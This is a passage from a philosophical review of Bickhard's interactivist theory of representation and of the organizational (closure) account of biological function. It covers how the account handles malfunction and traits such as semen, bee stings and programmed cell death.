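The second requirement rests on Bickhard's definition of content, in *Representational Content in Humans and Machines*, as the system's own knowledge of what a representation is supposed to represent. A selected-effects theorist needn't accept that definition, since perhaps a frog's state can be about flies without the frog knowing it.

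Bickhard argues that all four leading theories fail. On Millikan's theory, the content of the frog's state depends on what happened to earlier frogs. No frog has access to that history, so Bickhard thinks it has no access to the content either. Even if a frog did have access to the content, it could check it only by comparing it with whatever was in front of it, and to do that it would have to represent the thing again.

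Bickhard makes the same objection to Dretske's appeal to learning, and also objects to the claim that learning recruits an inner state *because* of what it indicates. A rat can't observe the correlation between its own brain state and a tone. Bickhard infers that this "because" can't be causal, and that Dretske's theory needs an observer who explains the rat's behavior and whose own representations then need explaining. That inference seems hasty. The correlation is why pressing the lever in that state produced food, whether or not anyone noticed it, and the food changed the rat's brain.

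Fodor ties the content of mental states to their lawful connections with things. But a horse on a dark night may set off someone's "cow" state, which would then seem to be about cows or dimly lit horses. Fodor answers that the mistakes depend on the correct cases, since horses wouldn't set off the state if cows didn't, but cows would set it off even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics one of the brain's chemical signals, such as dopamine, and locks onto the same receptor. The poison works only because the receptor accepts dopamine, which would fit whether or not the poison existed. The poison's effect therefore depends on dopamine's in the way Fodor describes, and something has gone wrong in the cell, but the cell hasn't misrepresented anything. Bickhard adds that an animal couldn't use this dependence to detect an error, because no animal has access to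 facts about what would have set off its states in other circumstances.

Cummins proposed in 1996 that a structure represents whatever shares that structure. In one of his examples, a toy car is steered by a peg that runs along a groove in a card, and it gets through a maze if the groove matches the route. Bickhard points out that the groove's shape matters only because the peg follows it. If the car responded to magnetism along the card, the same card would have a different structure for it. If the aim were to hit a particular wall, the card that gets the car through the maze would be the wrong one. Cummins's theory therefore needs an account of what determines what the car is supposed to do, which it lacks.

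The objections to Fodor and Cummins are strong. The objection to Millikan and Dretske depends on whether an animal must have access to content to detect errors. A frog that spits out a bitter pellet and snaps less readily at the next one needs a signal that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't need to know anything about its ancestors. Bickhard's own answer to the skeptic relies on a similar signal.

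### Starting to swim

Bickhard's positive account begins with the bacterium that swims toward sugar. He had already used functional presupposition to explain how one organ depends on another, and he now applies it to the world outside the body. When the bacterium starts to swim, it in effect treats its surroundings as suitable for swimming, and it may be wrong. Bickhard calls this an implicit predication about the environment, and he takes it to be the simplest case of something that can be true or false.

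A representation's content is the set of conditions under which the interaction would succeed. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard stresses that the system has no list of these conditions. They are implicit in what it does, just as someone walking across a frozen pond takes for granted that the ice will hold.

As the bacterium swims, its sensors and the machinery connected to them also pass through a series of states. Bickhard holds that a system is prepared for some series of internal states and not for others. If it enters a series it is not prepared for, its anticipation has failed, and it can respond to the failure. His simplest example is the bacterium's response to swimming toward less sugar.

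This is how Bickhard tries to escape the skeptic's circle in *Interactive Knowing*. The system only has to react when its own processes depart from the expected course; it doesn't compare a representation with the world. It can react without representing those processes, much as a fuse melts when the current is too strong. He calls this check functional rather than epistemic.

Bickhard thinks this account meets all five requirements. The system can register its errors, and both the preparation and the actual course of events are inside it, where it can compare them. Swimming has to depend on those outside conditions to be the activity it is. The account also doesn't assume that anything in the system already represents something.

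But "content" seems to refer to two things here. Bickhard's argument that content is accessible concerns what the system is prepared for internally, while his argument that content is internally related to the representation concerns conditions in the environment. The bacterium can check only what happens inside it. Bickhard can reply that the two are linked by definition, since the presupposed conditions are whichever ones are sufficient for the interaction to go as anticipated, so if it doesn't, at least one of them did not hold.

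This is an advantage over Millikan's theory, on which a frog's upset stomach is at best a sign that it didn't eat a fly. But a system can be in error without any internal sign of it. If a useless molecule set off the bacterium's sugar sensors, the bacterium would swim toward it, and nothing inside would go wrong until it began to starve. Bickhard allows for cases like this, because he requires only that a system can sometimes detect its errors.

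### Two flies, a worm and a hawk

A bacterium's sensors trigger swimming or tumbling directly. A frog, however, may be able to catch either of two flies, go after a worm, or jump into the water to escape a hawk whose shadow is passing overhead. Because it can't do all of these at once, it needs one function to keep track of its options and another to select among them. Bickhard calls the first function indication, and he thinks more familiar kinds of representation developed from it.

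An indication can be true or false even if the frog never acts on it. If the frog jumps away from the hawk instead, it is still true or false that flicking its tongue to the left would have led to a meal.

To set up the right indications, the frog has to respond differently to different scenes. Suppose that looking around leaves its brain in state A in some surroundings and in state B in others. Bickhard denies that state A represents anything yet, since it only separates one type of surroundings from another. Representation begins when state A leads the frog to indicate that a certain flick of the tongue would be followed by eating. He calls the sorting *contact* and distinguishes it from content. Textbook claims that neurons "encode" lines or sound frequencies describe contact, and he thinks that most theories of perception confuse the two.

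Indications are also conditional. Even when there are no flies about, the frog's brain is organized so that a fly would produce the indication. One interaction can also make another possible, as opening the refrigerator door lets you get a drink. In a complex animal, these conditional anticipations branch and link up into a web, which changes constantly as the animal acts and as things happen around it.

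A child's toy block corresponds to one region of such a web. The child can look at its front, turn it over to see the back, chew it or drop it, and can get from any of these possibilities to any other. These possibilities also survive many changes. If the block is in the toy box in the next room, the child can recover them all by going to the box and opening it. If someone burns the block, they are gone. For Bickhard, to represent the block is to have this stable, connected set of anticipations. He takes the analysis largely from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget.

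Bickhard extends this account of representation as anticipation to what people see at a glance. A straight edge falls unevenly across the eye's receptors, cutting through some and just missing others. If your gaze moves along the edge, that pattern stays the same, whereas it would change along a curve. To see the edge as straight is to anticipate that the pattern would stay the same if your gaze moved along it, even if your eyes don't move. Color works similarly. Moving your gaze around a red spot changes which receptors respond, but the changes form what mathematicians call a group, in which any two shifts add up to a single shift and a reverse shift undoes each one. On this account, seeing red is anticipating the group of changes characteristic of red.

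The most attractive part of Bickhard's theory is its explanation of why a block seems to have a back when you can see only its front. A theory based on incoming signals has to explain that separately.

### Failed actions and false beliefs

If to represent is to anticipate success in action, some representations are judged backward. Sailors can work out their position by treating the stars as points on a great sphere that turns around the Earth. A sailor who believed in the sphere would count as right because the method works well, although there is no such sphere. A frog that missed a fly because its tongue was injured would count as wrong, even if the fly was exactly where it seemed to be.

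Bickhard's point about the poison and the receptor was that functional errors differ from representational ones. He therefore has to explain why a bacterium that swims after the wrong molecule misrepresents its surroundings, while a nerve cell that responds to the wrong molecule doesn't. He could say that the bacterium is a whole agent dealing with its environment, but a nerve cell is also alive, and its response also does its job only if the right molecule is there. In systems this simple, it's hard to distinguish acting unsuccessfully from being wrong.

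In *Book review*, which discusses Bickhard's most recent book, Lundh (2025) takes him to accept something like this. On Lundh's reading, truth and falsehood first appear as practical success and failure. The ability to find errors in one's own presuppositions by reflecting on them comes later, and perhaps only in humans.

The theory does better with more complex animals. An indication can be false even when nobody acts on it, so falsity isn't the same as failed action. A large web of anticipations also helps to distinguish the two. Someone who believed in the sphere of stars would have other, false anticipations, such as that a spacecraft could crash into it. An animal that missed flies in every position would have some evidence that its tongue was at fault. A frog may not be able to use such evidence, but people often do.

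Enactivists, who build on the work of Maturana and Varela, also connect mind with the activity of living things, but many would say this is all skilled action, with no internal representation. In his 2016 comparison, Bickhard replies that their arguments work only against encodings. He cites Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who argue against computational and informational theories and, as he reads them, conclude that there are no mental representations. That conclusion doesn't follow if there is another kind of representation. He also points out that enactivists describe organisms as "making sense" of their surroundings. To do that, an organism has to rely on its past in ways that could be mistaken, and in his view anything that can be mistaken in this way represents.

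### What the frog's state is about

On Bickhard's account, the frog represents something close to "flicking my tongue this way will lead to eating", though not in words. He therefore doesn't have to choose between Millikan's answer, that the frog represents food, and Neander's, that it represents a small, dark, moving thing. The frog will survive only if state A usually occurs when there is a fly in the right place, but it doesn't have to represent that condition.

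Whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake then depends on where the anticipated interaction ends. The frog was right if the interaction ends with swallowing and wrong if it includes being nourished, although it may never register the error. The theory doesn't settle where the interaction ends, but a physiologist could investigate how far ahead a frog prepares. It's less clear what experiment could decide between Millikan and Neander.

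The implicit conditions are harder to accept as content. A successful flick of the tongue also requires that no pane of glass is in the way, that the fly isn't glued down, and so on without limit. Bickhard embraces this result and thinks it explains the frame problem, the difficulty of spelling out everything that an intelligent system takes for granted. But nobody would ordinarily say that a frog represents the absence of glass. His notion of content covers everything that has to go right, which is much broader than what "about flies" means.

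Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, adopts Bickhard's account and accepts that the simplest representations aren't about objects. A simple system may be able to detect its errors even though no objects exist *for* it. Objects appear only for a system that keeps updating an image of its situation and can detect what stays constant through the updates. This fits the toy block. It also means that when we say "the frog sees a fly," we may be describing the situation more as we see it than as the frog does.

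Anticipations seem better suited to representing kinds of things than particular things, even in the case of the block. Suppose someone swaps the block for an exact duplicate while the child is out of the room. The duplicate satisfies every anticipation about looking, turning and chewing, but the child would be wrong to think it was the same block. Bickhard holds that a web of anticipations can represent particular things, and he could add further anticipations, such as what the child would hear on asking whoever made the swap. But the child's mistake is about where the block has been, and explaining a mistake about the past by what might happen next seems roundabout.

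### The number three

Numbers can't be handled or viewed from different sides like physical objects. To explain how a system could represent them, Bickhard asks us to imagine one that tries something three times before giving up and handing control to another process. Its activity is an instance of three, but the system doesn't represent three. A second system that interacted with the first as the first interacts with the world could represent this feature of the first system's activity. A third could do the same with the second. Bickhard calls these levels of knowing and compares the ascent through them to Piaget's account of reflection.

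The proposal makes room for abstract thought but falls well short of an account of arithmetic. The claim that there is no largest prime number, for example, can't describe a pattern in anyone's mental activity, since nobody has run through all the primes. An interactivist might say that understanding the claim means anticipating how any attempt to list all the primes would turn out. Euclid's proof lends itself to this reading, because it gives a method for finding a prime that is missing from any finite list. Bickhard doesn't develop such cases in 2009, and he acknowledges that his examples of the block and the number three are only a start.

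In *The Whole Person*, Bickhard (2025) covers much more, including language, emotion and ethics, but argues against the same four rivals. Lundh admires the book but finds almost nothing in it about sentience, the capacity to have feelings such as pain and hunger. Bickhard describes experience as a flow of anticipation and says its felt qualities become explicit only when someone reflects on them. Lundh takes this to imply that only animals capable of reflection have feelings, and notes that most researchers in the area would disagree. A theory of representation alone wouldn't have to explain pain, but Bickhard offers his as the basis of a theory of whole persons.

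### Anticipation without self-maintenance

Bickhard was already describing anticipations as true or false thirteen years before he published the theory of function that is supposed to explain how they can be true or false. This raises the question of whether he needs that theory. He had connected knowledge with life from the start, writing in 1973 that knowing is an intrinsic characteristic of living systems, but the web, the block and the detection of errors can all be described without mentioning metabolism.

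His answer, in a note to *Interactivism*, is that "anticipation" is already a normative word. Two states can differ without either being an error, as when a river is higher this year than last. Something has to make one state a standard for the other, and Bickhard thinks self-maintenance does this. An agent has to select what to do next, and it will do badly if it keeps attempting things that aren't possible. His 2016 example is trying to open the refrigerator for a beer in the middle of a forest. Indicating what is possible is therefore useful to the agent, and a wrong indication has failed in its function.

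However, Bickhard describes success in two ways. In some places he counts an anticipation as correct if the activity helps to keep the system going, and in others if the activity goes as the system anticipated. A drug user may expect a high and get it while ruining his health. Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and die soon afterward. If a correct anticipation had to contribute to survival, the drug user's would be wrong even though he got what he expected, and the salmon's anticipations about the river would be wrong throughout the swim upstream.

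Bickhard would do better to say that an anticipation is true if the interaction would go as anticipated, whether or not that is good for the animal. Self-maintenance would then explain why anticipations have a standard of correctness, but it wouldn't determine the content of any particular anticipation.

That leaves self-maintenance with a smaller role, which other theories could fill. A selected-effects theorist could accept the frog's indications and the child's web, and add that indicating has a function because animals that did it accurately left more descendants. The error signal would have the same effects inside the animal on either theory. The two theories would still disagree about Millikan's accidental lion, and about anything that selection or learning has shaped to anticipate but that does nothing to maintain itself.

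## Function defined by closure, 2009 to 2015

Bickhard's theory of function had the awkward result that a candle flame's heat has a function, because it helps keep the flame burning. Mossio and colleagues kept his central idea, that functions are contributions to a system that sustains itself, but wanted a definition that applied to hearts and not to flames. They suspected that philosophers had paid little attention to Bickhard and McLaughlin partly because neither had put precise enough limits on what counts as a function.

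### Three conditions

On their definition, which they call the organizational account, a trait has a function if and only if it meets three conditions:

1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organization of a system.
2. That organization produces and maintains the trait.
3. The system is organizationally differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct parts that each contribute differently to maintaining it.

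The heart meets all three conditions. Its pumping carries nutrients to the cells and waste away from them, and helps keep the body's temperature and acidity steady. The body grew the heart and keeps its muscle alive. It also produced lungs, kidneys and other parts, which help maintain the body in other ways.

The first two conditions form a loop like the one in Wright's formula. The heart is there because it pumps, since the body would otherwise die and the heart with it. The pumping, in turn, happens because the heart is there. This loop occurs within one animal's life, so it explains the heart's presence without appeal to ancestors. It also provides the standard of success, which is the same conditional norm Bickhard used.

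The eye has a function too. It turns light into nerve signals, which help a person find food and avoid danger, and the body maintains the eye in return.

Oxygen contributes as much to staying alive as the heart does, but the body doesn't produce it, so it fails the second condition. Mossio and colleagues call oxygen, food and gravity useful rather than functional. Oxygen's role in the body doesn't explain why oxygen exists. By the same reasoning, a pacemaker is useful to the patient but has no function in the patient's body, because that body neither made it nor can repair it. A transplanted heart is harder to classify. Another body made it, but the patient's body soon begins to replace its proteins, so it may start out as merely useful and acquire a function over the following weeks.

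The flame fails only the third condition. Its heat sustains the burning, and the burning produces the heat. A flame contains many kinds of molecules, but that isn't enough for differentiation, because all the reactions feed into a single pattern, the flame itself, and no part contributes in its own way. Mossio and colleagues say the same of hurricanes, convection cells, and the water cycle. The philosopher Michael Ruse had used the water cycle to argue that circular causation isn't enough for function.

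To show where differentiation begins, they imagine a set of molecules that speed up the production of more molecules like themselves. However complicated these molecules are, they have no functions, because they all do the same thing. Suppose some of them start making a second kind of molecule, which forms a membrane around the set and keeps its raw materials concentrated. The original molecules and the membrane now help maintain the system in different ways, so both have functions.

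If two parts are enough for closure, a whole candle is a harder case than its flame. Air rising past the candle cools the rim, so the wax melts into a cup, which holds the liquid that feeds the wick. The flame therefore seems to shape a separate structure that helps sustain it. A defender of the closure account could answer that the flame only hollows out wax that somebody else supplied, but animals also build themselves from materials they find.

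The first condition excludes the weight of Boorse's obese man, which does nothing to maintain his body. Critics have since raised harder cases of this kind, such as panic disorder. Traits that serve only reproduction also seem to fail the first condition. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno tried to solve this problem in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (2011).

### More than one way to stay alive

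People can live without sight, so a trait can help maintain an organization without being necessary for life. Mossio and colleagues explain this with "regimes of self-maintenance", the different ways a member of a class, such as human beings, can be organized while staying alive and remaining in that class. Someone who loses their sight has to find new ways of getting around and obtaining food, and so moves to another regime.

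The eye's function is dispensable because some human regimes of self-maintenance do without it, but every regime needs blood to be pumped, so that function is indispensable. Mossio and colleagues add that whether a function is indispensable depends on the surroundings, as self-maintenance always does. An artificial heart can now take over the pumping for a time, but only where there are hospitals.

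On Mossio and colleagues' account, a dispensable trait contributes in the sense that the *specific* organization the system has adopted wouldn't exist without it. This is a weak requirement unless something limits how finely we describe an organization. If a man has been obese for years, his heart, joints and habits have adapted to his weight, and that exact organization wouldn't exist without it. Mossio and colleagues need a way to identify regimes that doesn't already include the trait in question, and they don't give one.

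Regimes also allow one trait to have several functions. A nose warms and moistens the air we breathe, and also holds up eyeglasses. Mossio and colleagues call warming and moistening air its primary function, because the nose makes this contribution in the more basic regime that produces and maintains it. Holding up glasses is a secondary function, which belongs to a more complex regime that includes opticians. Glasses help a shortsighted person cross the road safely, which helps preserve the person and therefore the nose.

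The primary function need not be essential to survival, since the eye's primary function is to respond to light and people can live without that. A secondary function also doesn't depend on the primary one, because a nose that no longer lets air through can still hold up a pair of glasses.

Unlike Bickhard, Mossio and colleagues allow that even the heart's noise may have a secondary function, because it can help a doctor save the patient. They also don't require a contribution to be frequent.

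Many philosophers would consider this a mistake. In *There Are No Ahistorical Theories of Function*, Garson argues that a theory should at least imply that helping us breathe is a function of the nose and holding up glasses is not. Mossio and colleagues can reply that their ranking of functions preserves what matters in this distinction. They expect primary functions usually to match the effects that natural selection favored, because simpler regimes tend to be older.

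The ranking works well for the nose but less well for a bird's wing feathers, which help it fly and keep it warm. A regime without flight is presumably simpler, so flight would be a secondary function of these feathers, even though their shape suits them for flying. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as the basic regime depends on how we define the class and its environment.

The two theories also disagree about some cases. If a trait has become useless, selected-effects theorists may say that it still has its old function, depending on how recent the selection must be. Mossio and colleagues say only that it *had* one. On their theory, as on Bickhard's, a useful new trait has a function at once.

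### Constraints

In 2009, Mossio and colleagues described closure as a circular relation between a large-scale pattern and the small-scale processes that produce it. A flame meets this definition, so they needed differentiation as a separate condition. Montévil and Mossio proposed a stricter definition in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015).

They built on Rosen's idea that an organism makes whatever makes its parts, but found it too abstract for a biologist to know what to look for in a real cell. They also drew on the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman's point that a cell's structures direct energy, which the cell uses to build those same structures. An engine's cylinder also directs energy, in the push of hot gas, but the engine didn't build the cylinder.

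Montévil and Mossio begin by separating processes from constraints. Processes are changes that produce, alter or use up something, such as the movement of oxygen or the breakdown of sugar. A constraint influences a process and comes through it unchanged. More exactly, suppose that a process turns A into B. A structure C is a constraint on that process at a timescale τ if it satisfies two conditions:

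- The process leads to B differently under the influence of C than it would without C.
- The features of C that make this difference stay the same throughout the process, at timescale τ.

A structure is a constraint only on a particular process and at a particular timescale. Blood vessels, for example, are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They carry it close to every cell, whereas without them it would only spread gradually through the tissues. Their layout stays the same during the minute or so that blood takes to circulate, although the body grows new vessels over longer periods. Similarly, an enzyme speeds up a reaction that might otherwise take centuries. It changes briefly when it binds to the molecules it acts on, but returns to its original state by the end of the reaction. Over hours or days, it breaks down.

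A constraint directs energy but doesn't supply any. Montévil and Mossio argue that this is true even of the heart, which pushes the blood, because the push comes from chemical energy in the muscle cells, which each beat partly uses up. The heart's chambers, the machinery inside its muscle cells and the pathways that carry its electrical signals survive the beat. Strictly speaking, this architecture is the constraint, and it channels the chemical energy into moving blood.

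This seems to deny functions to substances that the body makes to use up. The liver stores sugar as glycogen and breaks it down between meals. By the 2009 conditions, glycogen has the function of storing energy, but it doesn't survive the process that releases that energy, so it isn't a constraint on that process. Montévil and Mossio could assign the function to the enzymes that build and break down glycogen. They treat ATP, the molecule that carries energy around the cell, similarly. ATP isn't a constraint on a reaction that consumes its energy, but it is one on the whole transfer of energy between reactions, because it ends up as it began.

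### When constraints maintain one another

Constraints wear out, and something has to repair or replace them. A constraint C₁ at timescale τ₁ depends on a constraint C₂ at timescale τ₂ if C₂ constrains a process that produces features C₁ needs for its role. For example, an enzyme depends on the ribosomes, which assemble it, and on the messenger RNA they use as a template. Neither is used up in making the enzyme.

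The supporting constraint may work more slowly than the one it supports, as a ribosome does when it builds a fast-acting enzyme. It may also work faster, as when cells make the enzyme alkaline phosphatase much more quickly than that enzyme helps to harden bone. Montévil and Mossio argue that a closed set must contain both kinds of dependence. In a simple ring of constraints that work at different speeds, for example, the constraints cannot all depend on slower ones, because each would then have to be slower than itself.

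C₁ depends *directly* on C₂ if, for at least one of the features in question, no process after the one that C₂ constrains helps to produce it. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends directly on at least one other member and has at least one other member that depends on it, directly or indirectly. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not divide into two closed sets, since otherwise two unconnected animals could count as one system.

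Montévil and Mossio require direct dependence because indirect dependence is so common. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, the hunters and cooks depend on each other. But hunting helps maintain the cooks' bodies only through other processes, so Montévil and Mossio wouldn't treat the group as one closed system.

On this version, functions are what constraints do as members of a closed set. A closed set must have at least two members, so it already has some differentiation, and a flame that constitutes only one constraint can't be closed. In *Biological pathology from an organizational perspective* (Saborido and Moreno, 2015), the third condition for having a function therefore becomes that the system realizes closure.

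The closure account excludes the water cycle for a different reason. Clouds become rain, and rain becomes rivers, but Montévil and Mossio deny that these constrain one another. The sun and the ground drive and direct the cycle from outside. Mossio and Bich (2017), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, think closure is highly unlikely outside biology, but they leave open whether systems like flames determine themselves in some simpler way.

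### Four constraints in a bacterium

The bacterium *E. coli* can live in water that contains only sugar and a few salts. It then has to make all its own amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Consider four of its constraints, with rough figures for a growing cell:

| Constraint | Process it channels | Time for one run | How long it lasts | What it depends on directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
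| RNA polymerase | Copying a gene into RNA | 20 seconds | Hours | Ribosomes, messenger RNA |
| Messenger RNA | Putting amino acids in order | 20 seconds | About 5 minutes | RNA polymerase |
| Ribosomes | Joining amino acids into a protein | 20 seconds | Hours | RNA polymerase, messenger RNA |
| Tryptophan synthase | Making the amino acid tryptophan | Under a second | Hours | Ribosomes, messenger RNA |

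All four last much longer than one run of the process they channel, so they qualify as constraints. They also support one another. RNA polymerase is a protein, so ribosomes build it. Ribosomes consist of protein and RNA, and the polymerase makes the RNA. Tryptophan synthase supports the others by making tryptophan, which ribosomes build into proteins, including the polymerase. If we take the cell's DNA and membrane as given, the four form a closed set.

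Suppose the antibiotic rifampicin stops the polymerase from starting new copies. Copies already under way finish within a minute or so. If half the remaining messenger RNA breaks down every five minutes, only a sixteenth is left after 20 minutes. The ribosomes are still intact but have almost no templates, so the cell makes hardly any new protein. Tryptophan synthase can go on working for hours, although the cell now has little use for tryptophan. The cell cannot replace its enzymes and membrane pumps as they wear out, and eventually it can no longer maintain itself.

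If the cell lost tryptophan synthase instead, it could still grow in water with plenty of tryptophan to absorb. In sugar and salts alone, it would run short of tryptophan, and its ribosomes would stall wherever a protein required some. Even a normal *E. coli* cell makes much less of the enzyme when it has tryptophan from outside. The enzyme's function is therefore dispensable, belonging to the regime in which the cell makes its own tryptophan and not to the one in which it absorbs it.

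The remaining three constraints would still satisfy the definition by themselves, and so might many other small groups in the cell. To avoid counting each group as a separate organism, Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that anyone has described. They acknowledge that biologists usually lack a complete description.

The definition is hard to apply to the hours after the drug takes effect. Montévil and Mossio hold that closure exists only over an interval long enough to include the processes by which the parts maintain one another. Tryptophan synthase is still doing what it did before, but nothing will replace it when it breaks down. It either still has its function or lost it when the drug arrived, depending on which interval we choose. The drug has stopped the polymerase, and it may seem that the polymerase no longer has a function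 it could be failing to perform.

### The stopped heart again

In their 2009 paper, Mossio and colleagues define a dysfunctional trait as one that meets the second and third conditions but not the first. The body still produces and maintains it, but it no longer makes its contribution. However, a trait must meet all three conditions to have a function. Taken literally, the definition implies that a stopped heart has no function and so isn't failing at anything, a problem it shares with Cummins's theory.

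The best reply is that their definition concerns *types* of trait. They also say that dysfunction is relative to a regime in a class of systems. The stopped heart contributes nothing in this patient, but it belongs to a type whose members pump blood in human beings, so it is failing by the standard of its class.

This depends on what makes the patient a member of the class. Mossio and colleagues identify a class by a minimal set of processes and constraints that all its members share. For humans, that set must include pumping blood, since every human regime includes it. By that test, a patient whose heart has just stopped pumping is no longer a member of the class, so the standard would stop applying to the heart as soon as the heart failed to meet it.

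The reply doesn't work much better for dispensable functions. A person who goes blind moves to a regime that doesn't need sight, so their eyes are failing only by the standard of the old regime, and it isn't clear why that standard should still apply. Someone blind from birth never had an old regime, so the standard has to come from other people.

Defining the class by what its members typically do is risky, as Garson explains in a discussion of causal-role theories. If everyone's heart stopped at once, stopped hearts would be typical, so none of them would be dysfunctional. He gives a real example of damage that can spread through a population, the poisoning of frogs and toads by ultraviolet radiation. One could instead count what was typical over a long period, including the past, or define the class by common descent. Both options correctly count the stopped hearts as dysfunctional, but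 a heart's function then no longer depends only on how the body is organized now, which was supposed to be the theory's advantage over selected-effects theories.

### A standard within one body

Saborido and Moreno instead look for the standard in the individual, in how its body regulates itself. When an animal is in danger, its heart speeds up, its digestion slows down and its liver releases sugar. Each organ therefore has to be able to work within a range, and the regulatory system determines where in that range it should work at a given time.

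On their account, a trait malfunctions when it can't achieve an effect within the range that the rest of the organism presupposes, and the regulatory system reacts to the failure but doesn't fully make up for it. In heart failure, for example, the heart delivers less blood than the other organs need. The body adjusts, perhaps by limiting movement, but the patient still can't run.

Saborido and Moreno's most detailed example is aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The opening normally measures 3 to 4 square centimeters, and blood flow is hardly disturbed until it shrinks to about a third of its normal size. After that, the heart has to build up more pressure than there is in the artery beyond the valve. The difference may be 10 to 15 millimeters of mercury when the opening measures about 1.4 square centimeters, and 70 when it measures 0.6. The wall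 of the heart's main pumping chamber thickens, which can keep blood flow normal for years. They would say that the valve is structurally abnormal throughout but malfunctions only when the body can no longer compensate.

That is surprising, since a surgeon may already be planning to replace the valve. But their account avoids some of the difficulties about classes, because doctors can examine how one patient's organs work together without asking how most hearts work. It also explains how a part can do its job badly. A heart with a narrowed valve still pumps, so it meets the original conditions for having a function, but it pumps less blood than the other organs need.

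The closure account can deal with a heart that has stopped completely only by changing the definition of function. Saborido and Moreno repeat the three conditions, which require a contribution, but they also say that a trait has a function when the organization that produces it *presupposes* that it will have some effect. A stopped heart contributes nothing, so it has no function under the three conditions, but it still has one under the second statement because the other organs need it to pump. The second statement gives the right answer. It is close to Bickhard's account, with a regulated range added, and if it is correct, the first of the original conditions is too strict.

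Moreno and Mossio gave a related account in a 2015 book, distinguishing the norms of the body's basic upkeep from the norms of regulation. In their example, a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle, carries enough blood while a person is at rest. When the person has to run from danger, the nervous system signals the body to switch to a more active regime, but the artery can't widen enough. It meets the norms of basic upkeep but not those of regulation, so it malfunctions. Barandiaran (2025) criticizes this account in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*.

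Barandiaran objects that this definition leaves out ordinary cases. A stiffened artery that carries too little blood even at rest doesn't count as malfunctioning, because no switch between regimes has taken place. The definition also doesn't cover faults in regulation, such as the nervous system never sending the signal to prepare for danger. He traces both gaps to the assumption that functions are all or nothing. If the only standard is whether the organism is alive, every part counts as functioning until the organism dies.

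### How fast a part has to act

Barandiaran replaces this standard with a graded one. He describes a very simple cell by two quantities, the amount of food coming in and the amount of a chemical the cell makes from it. With plenty of both, the cell can live indefinitely. With too little food, it is still alive but will die unless the supply increases. If the chemical has run too low, no increase in food can save the cell.

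The norm applies in the middle case, which he calls the precarious region. At each point in that region, it requires the smallest steady change that would keep the cell from dying. A cell close to starvation has to increase its intake faster than one with large reserves. A part works properly if it changes things in the required direction and quickly enough.

A part can then fail in more than one way. In an animal that is getting too cold, a part that warms it too slowly is *subfunctional*, one that cools it further is *malfunctional*, and one that does nothing is *nonfunctional*. The stopped heart is nonfunctional, and to meet the norm it must start again within minutes. Once the patient is beyond saving, the norm no longer applies, because nothing the heart could do would help. That seems acceptable, though a pathologist would still say that the heart had failed.

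This approach has more trouble with failures that the body compensates for. If one kidney stops working, the other grows and filters more blood, so the patient may be in no danger. Barandiaran replies that the extra work damages the remaining kidney over time. He also takes the body's space and matching blood vessels for two kidneys as another sign that it presupposes both. The first reply depends on how much damage there is, and many kidney donors stay healthy for decades. The second reply no longer measures failure by danger to life.

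Blindness from birth raises the same difficulty. Brain areas that usually process sight often help with touch and hearing instead, and a blind person may live as long as anyone else. Barandiaran could point out that the eyelids and eye muscles are arranged around a working eye, as the blood vessels are around a second kidney. But these parts can last whether or not the eye sees. If nothing in the person's body needs the eyes to respond to light, saying that the eyes malfunction requires comparing the person with other people or with ancestors.

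## Reproductive traits and the charge of hidden history, 2009 to 2018

The closure account ties a part's function to the upkeep of the system that made the part. Mossio and colleagues illustrated their three conditions with hearts and eyes, which help their owner stay alive. But some parts don't help an animal survive, and a few kill it. Selected-effects theorists can easily explain why such parts have functions, because the parts helped spread the genes that produce them. The closure account needs another explanation, and critics argue that the one its defenders chose still relies on facts about ancestors.

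### Parts that do nothing for their bearer

A donkey's semen has the function of fertilizing eggs. The donkey makes the semen but would live just as long without it, so the semen fails the first condition, that a part help maintain the system. Semen does help produce a foal, but the foal didn't make it, so for the foal it fails the second condition, that the system produce and maintain the part. Saborido and colleagues accept that semen doesn't meet both conditions in any individual animal.

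The problem extends beyond reproductive organs. In *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, Artiga and Martínez give the example of greylag geese, which call to stop their young from trying to fly too early. The calls help the goslings survive but don't benefit the adult.

A worker honeybee's sting has barbs, so when she stings a mammal, it sticks in the skin and tears out of her body, and she soon dies. She usually has no offspring. The sting protects the queen, whose eggs become more workers, so it benefits the colony rather than the bee or her descendants.

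Healthy bodies also kill their own cells through apoptosis, or programmed cell death, in which a cell takes itself apart in an orderly way. Holt concentrates on the enzyme caspase-3. When a cell receives a signal to die, caspase-3 cuts a protein that normally inhibits another enzyme, which is then free to cut up the cell's DNA. Caspase-3 also helps break the cell into fragments, which other cells consume. Apoptosis removes the tissue between an embryo's fingers and disposes of cells with damaged DNA. About ten billion cells die this way every day in an adult human.

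Caspase-3 helps maintain the animal but not the cell. Because it is destroyed along with the cell, it doesn't contribute to its own maintenance. A heart, by contrast, keeps itself supplied with blood by pumping.

### Two definitions or one

Schlosser's and McLaughlin's accounts already covered semen, because they counted a part's reappearance in the next generation as its reproduction. Saborido and colleagues discuss an objection that the philosopher Craig Delancey raised in 2006. A heart's pumping helps that same heart last, whereas semen that fertilizes an egg eventually leads to different semen in a different animal. Delancey thought that Schlosser's definition covered both cases only because it was vague about which system the part belongs to.

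He proposed a disjunctive definition, on which a part has a function if it meets either of two sets of conditions. In simplified form, they are:

- **Self-sustaining function.** The part has an effect that is indirectly necessary for that same part to last, and all of this happens within one complex system.
- **Self-reproducing function.** The part has an effect that is indirectly necessary for another part of the same type to exist, either in the same system or in another system of the same type.

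Holt thinks that programmed cell death requires the second clause. Suppose a damaged cell would have grown into a fatal tumor if caspase-3 hadn't helped to kill it. The animal survives and makes more caspase-3 in other cells, so the cell's death was necessary for later copies of the enzyme. Holt acknowledges that a copy that leads to another copy doesn't maintain itself, so Delancey needs some other reason to say that it is there for the sake of its effect.

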